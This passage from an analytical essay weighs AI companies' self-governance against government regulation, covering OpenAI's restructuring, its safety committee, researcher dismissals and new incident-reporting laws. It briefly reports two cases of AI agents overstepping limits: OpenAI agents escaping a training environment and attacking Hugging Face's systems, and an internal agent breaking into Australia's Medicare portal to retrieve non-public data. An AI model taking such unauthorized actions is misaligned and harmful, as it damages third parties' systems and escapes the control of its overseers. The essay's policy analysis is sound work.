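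The investors got much of what they wanted, including the removal of the caps on their returns. The non-profit received a 26% stake, and will get more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years. Altman argued that caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. Obsolete replied that investors would hardly have fought such high caps unless they now thought OpenAI might reach them.

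The two states attached conditions, some stricter than anything the old board had. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the corporation's board but may attend all its meetings and receives whatever its directors receive, which partly fills the information gap McCauley complained about.

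The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds quarterly meetings with senior managers and requires 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to give up control. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute. OpenAI is no longer a case of pure self-governance, because outside officials can now enforce these terms. This supports McCauley's view that companies need an authority above them. But the officials also chose to work through an internal committee, which suggests they see some value in such bodies.

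It is unclear whether the committee is independent enough. Apart from Kolter, the non-profit's and the corporation's boards initially had the same members. Page Hedley, a former employee who campaigned against the restructuring, told Obsolete that this undermined the non-profit's power to hire and fire the corporation's directors. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the overlap mattered somewhat less, because the directors still have a legal duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce.

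### OpenAI in 2026

Paul Christiano joined the non-profit board and its safety committee in September 2026, three years after the old board had considered him for a seat. OpenAI now has the sort of director McCauley said it had failed to appoint, but this may not show that self-governance works, because California had required OpenAI to add, within a year, a second director who sat only on the non-profit's board. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that Christiano arrived about six weeks before the deadline. He and Kolter hold two of the board's 11 seats.

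Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, offers limited reassurance about self-governance. Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, though he warned that these figures were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable, and he asked the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is close to McCauley's position, but Christiano still joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably.

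The committee could already halt releases in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team shortly beforehand. The power to halt releases does little to prevent harm that a model causes during training. But the committee's remit also covers development, so the incident points to a weakness in how the safeguards worked in practice more than in the committee's formal powers.

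In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported. The three gave a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the safety committee and two other oversight bodies. They wrote that Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation, had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still working out. They also wrote that Wang had accidentally opened an executive's sensitive email through access she had already asked the company to remove, and that she had reported it within minutes.

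Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither account shows that profit was the motive. The episode is more relevant to candor, because part-time directors depend on employees to tell them awkward things, and the three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They also lacked the kind of protection Caputo recommends for safety staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed. Their request suggests that OpenAI was free to end the pause when it liked.

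The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR. In November, however, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would begin assessing its models from inside the company, which counts in its favour. But these outside assessors are there at OpenAI's invitation, which would be easier to withdraw than a law would be to repeal.

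### Anthropic's pause commitments

The most relevant test of self-governance outside OpenAI came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Critics emphasized this in a statement that November and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause quite directly supports McCauley's call for outside regulation. Anthropic had made the promise to itself, so it could withdraw it without asking anyone outside. The withdrawal is weaker support for her view that profit pressure is what makes self-governance fail. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals and may not slow them down, and a charity with no investors would face the same problem if it wanted to stay at the frontier. Competition and profit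 are hard to separate, since falling behind also makes it harder to raise money. But if competition is the main cause, even a board fully insulated from profit pressure might reasonably abandon a pause that nobody else had agreed to.

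## External regulation: what McCauley asked for and what followed

A government can bind every competitor at once, which no company's board can do. In their Economist article, Toner and McCauley called on governments to establish "effective regulatory frameworks now", as Business Insider quotes it, and suggested starting with transparency requirements and incident tracking. These proposals were more modest than a common pause or licences that companies would need before releasing a model, which they could have argued for on the same grounds.

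Transparency rules require companies to disclose facts about their models and how they test them. Under incident tracking, companies report failures to a central office, which records them and looks for patterns. Both measures would give governments more information about what AI companies are doing, but neither would let officials stop a release.

Some investors and Washington lawmakers were calling for minimal regulation at the time, citing the internet's growth in the 1990s. Toner and McCauley thought the comparison was misleading. The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation*, a commentary that paraphrases their article, lists harms that a lack of early rules made worse, including misinformation and child exploitation. It also gives examples of successful rules, such as those on seat belts and milk safety.

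The internet's harms are easier to see in hindsight, though, and it is hard to say which rules adopted in 1996 would have prevented them without sacrificing much of the growth. Seat belts are also an awkward precedent for acting early, because the United States required them in new cars only from 1968, after decades of crashes had shown what killed people. But the example does support incident tracking, since somebody had to collect the crash records first.

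Toner and McCauley also warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies most, or form "moats" that protect early leaders from competition. They raised the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is meant to control, and suggested that Altman's own calls for regulation might be self-serving.

A month earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security had set up an AI safety board whose 22 members included Altman and the heads of Nvidia and Alphabet. Business Insider considered company leaders overrepresented. The board shows how readily officials turn to the industry for expertise, though it was not a case of regulatory capture, because it could only make recommendations.

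McCauley returned to regulation in her deposition. TechCrunch reported in May 2026, when the jury saw the video, that she treated OpenAI's internal failures as a reason for stronger government regulation and thought it was a poor arrangement to leave such decisions to one chief executive. She was speaking in 2025, so she was not responding to the incidents of 2026. Her objection to leaving decisions to one person does not by itself justify regulation, because a stronger board would also take them out of that person's hands. The argument for regulation also depends on her claim that such boards give way under pressure.

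### What incident tracking could have told the board

Incident tracking would have given the directors a source of information besides Altman, at least for some of what they missed.

If the law had required companies to report any use of a model on the public before its safety review, the test of GPT-4 in India would have been reportable. Someone at OpenAI or Microsoft would have had to send a government office a written account of what happened by a deadline, with a penalty for leaving things out. The directors could then have asked for the filing. A transparency rule requiring OpenAI to state which reviews each model had passed would similarly have helped with the disputed GPT-4 approvals.

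This only works if the law counts a skipped review as an incident. Many reporting laws count only events that cause serious harm, and nobody has shown that the test in India hurt anyone. The filing would go to the government, so the directors would also need to know it existed or have a right to a copy.

Reporting requirements would not have helped with other complaints. An incident register would not record what Altman said about Toner's seat or which candidates he preferred for the board. The directors learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, and a public notice that day would not have told them any sooner.

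### OpenAI's position on regulation

Taylor and Summers disputed the two women's account of events at OpenAI but agreed with them that AI requires effective regulation. They said OpenAI had been talking to government officials, according to Kachwala in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced a new safety committee led by its own directors, so the step it took that week was more self-governance.

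California's SB 1047, a bill before the state legislature in 2024, tested whether OpenAI's general support for regulation extended to specific rules. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. In August, less than three months after Taylor and Summers's article, Jason Kwon wrote to the bill's author on OpenAI's behalf to oppose it. He argued that it would slow innovation and push engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

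OpenAI was less critical of SB 53, a narrower bill that Newsom signed in September 2025. It asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already joined comparable federal or European arrangements, but unlike Anthropic, it did not endorse the bill. The request is reasonable if those arrangements are as strict as SB 53, but otherwise it would let companies avoid some of the law's requirements.

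Altman's position has changed more than OpenAI's letters suggest. In May 2023 he proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by June 2026 he was urging Congress to reject mandatory approval before release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead.

This reversal makes it less clear that his calls for regulation were self-serving. Licences would probably have been hardest on newcomers, so OpenAI stood to gain from them in 2023. But if he wanted licences to keep rivals out, it is odd that he dropped the idea once OpenAI had more rivals. Perhaps licensing appeals to a company with a clear lead but becomes a burden once it has close competitors. He may also have changed his mind about how slow an approval system would be.

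Altman's 2026 position is fairly close to the Economist article, in which Toner and McCauley didn't ask for approvals before release either. Government testing would give officials some of the visibility that Toner and McCauley wanted. The main difference is that they wanted requirements, whereas companies can decline to take part in the testing programme.

OpenAI also expanded its policy team in September 2026, as bipartisan efforts to regulate AI intensified (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*). A larger team could help officials write better laws or help OpenAI weaken them. Either way, it makes it harder for policymakers to "act independently of leading AI companies", as Toner and McCauley wanted them to.

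### Can governments do it well?

McCauley's argument shows that self-governance is unreliable. It doesn't show that governments would do better, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

Officials usually know less about frontier models than the people who build them, and they write rules slowly. An article in City Journal quotes a paper by the legal scholar Aram Gavoor, who argues that regulators' ambitions exceed their capacity and that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". Regulators who lack knowledge have to get it from the companies, which is how regulatory capture often begins. Large companies can also hire compliance staff more easily than start-ups can, so rules meant to restrain the largest companies may protect them from competition.

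Toner and McCauley anticipated much of this. The first steps they chose are a fairly good answer to officials' limited knowledge, because officials can require reports of an event before they know how to prevent it. Disclosure rules will also probably go out of date more slowly than technical standards. The article recognised that rules would still need regular adjustment as people learned more about AI.

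Legislators have found a workable way to limit the burden on small companies. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power. Start-ups with less revenue are exempt from most of the paperwork, but the exemption could also cover a dangerous model that is inexpensive to build.

Their answer on regulatory capture is weaker. They told policymakers to be independent and vigilant, but did not say who would pay for the regulator's experts or how to stop those experts from leaving for the companies. This objection is also the one most like their own complaint about OpenAI, because a regulator that depends on AI companies for information is in roughly the same position as a board that depends on its chief executive, although the regulator can fine a company for lying.

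City Journal instead proposes self-regulation that begins within the industry. This might work for professional standards, but it is still self-governance, so McCauley's objection applies to it too.

*Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a middle course in which governments license private regulators to do more of the regulating. It argues that it is hard to control AI with text-based statutes and regulations. A California bill, SB 813, drew on a similar idea. According to The Dispatch, private bodies licensed by the state's attorney general would have set standards, and developers who met them would have received protection against tort claims, or lawsuits over harm.

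Private regulators could probably hire better engineers than a government can. But if developers can choose their regulator, regulators have a reason to be lenient to win business. That would bring back the profit pressure McCauley worried about, this time on the regulators, unless the state were willing to withdraw licences. The legal shield would make leniency more harmful, because a lax standard would also deprive injured people of their claims.

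### The law in late 2026

Legislators have adopted much of what the article asked for, at least on paper:

| Law | Status | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, due to take effect January 2027 | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours |
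| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible a year later under the Act's timetable | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Australia's planned AI law | Bill expected in 2027 | Not yet settled | "Rapidly" |

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it lets the state seek penalties of up to $1 million if they break it. This mixes self-governance with external regulation, since companies still write their own rules but face legal risk if they ignore them. It addresses only part of McCauley's worry, because a company under commercial pressure might follow its framework but weaken the next version, and $1 million is little to a company with OpenAI's revenue.

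The federal government has mostly resisted outside regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, but in December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the danger to SB 53 and the RAISE Act comes from judges and Congress. According to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, Trump was calling on the industry in October 2026 to police itself on safety, and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week were delighted.

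That leaves the states. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that California has demanded information from the company after a series of incidents. A subpoena can force a company to disclose facts it would rather keep private, but officials first have to know that there is something to ask about. Reporting duties are meant to give them that knowledge.

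### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website is a good test of such duties, because the facts are fairly well documented and OpenAI accepts that it should have told the government sooner.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute. It then broke into the reporting portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

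OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) puts the whole delay at 84 days, counting from 18 June US time. About 55 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and 29 after. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings.

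None of the laws in the table clearly required it to report sooner. Australia had no general duty to report AI incidents. Its privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold, but here the company's software broke into someone else's system and apparently took no personal details. SB 53 was in force, but the breach caused no known injury and fell far below the law's threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act had not taken effect.

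The EU's rules come closest, because the voluntary code, which OpenAI signed, covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. Whether this breach was serious enough is arguable. Even if it was, the report would have gone to EU officials, with no guarantee that they would have told the Australian government.

Toner and McCauley's proposal would have helped only if Australia, or a country that shared reports with it, had adopted a broad version. Under SB 53's 15-day deadline, counted from 12 August, the notice would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before it came. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due by 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI documented the breach. That would have required a separate duty to monitor agents while they run.

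A deadline that starts at discovery could even discourage companies from looking for breaches if they expect a penalty for whatever they find. OpenAI found the breach because it chose to search its old records after the Hugging Face attack. The Australian government's review seems to address this problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), one of the review's 18 recommendations is to explore legal protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses.

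The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, so nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours. The government took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. These delays give some support to doubts about regulators' capacity. But a reporting law would normally name an office to receive reports, and a notice sent there should have reached the right people faster.

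The breach also recalls the old board's complaint. Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister at the time, met Altman earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. As with the test in India, his silence may have been innocent. A legal duty to report makes that question less important, because the company would owe the government a report regardless of what its chief executive knew.

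On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations. The planned AI regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to report incidents rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This would go beyond the two first steps in the Economist article. It is still a plan, because the review only asks officials to consider mandatory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty.

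The review also asks officials to consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh would go further and make the people in charge criminally liable, because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, was more concerned about staffing. Its chief executive asked where the government would find people to test the models and investigate incidents, and how anyone would know they were competent.
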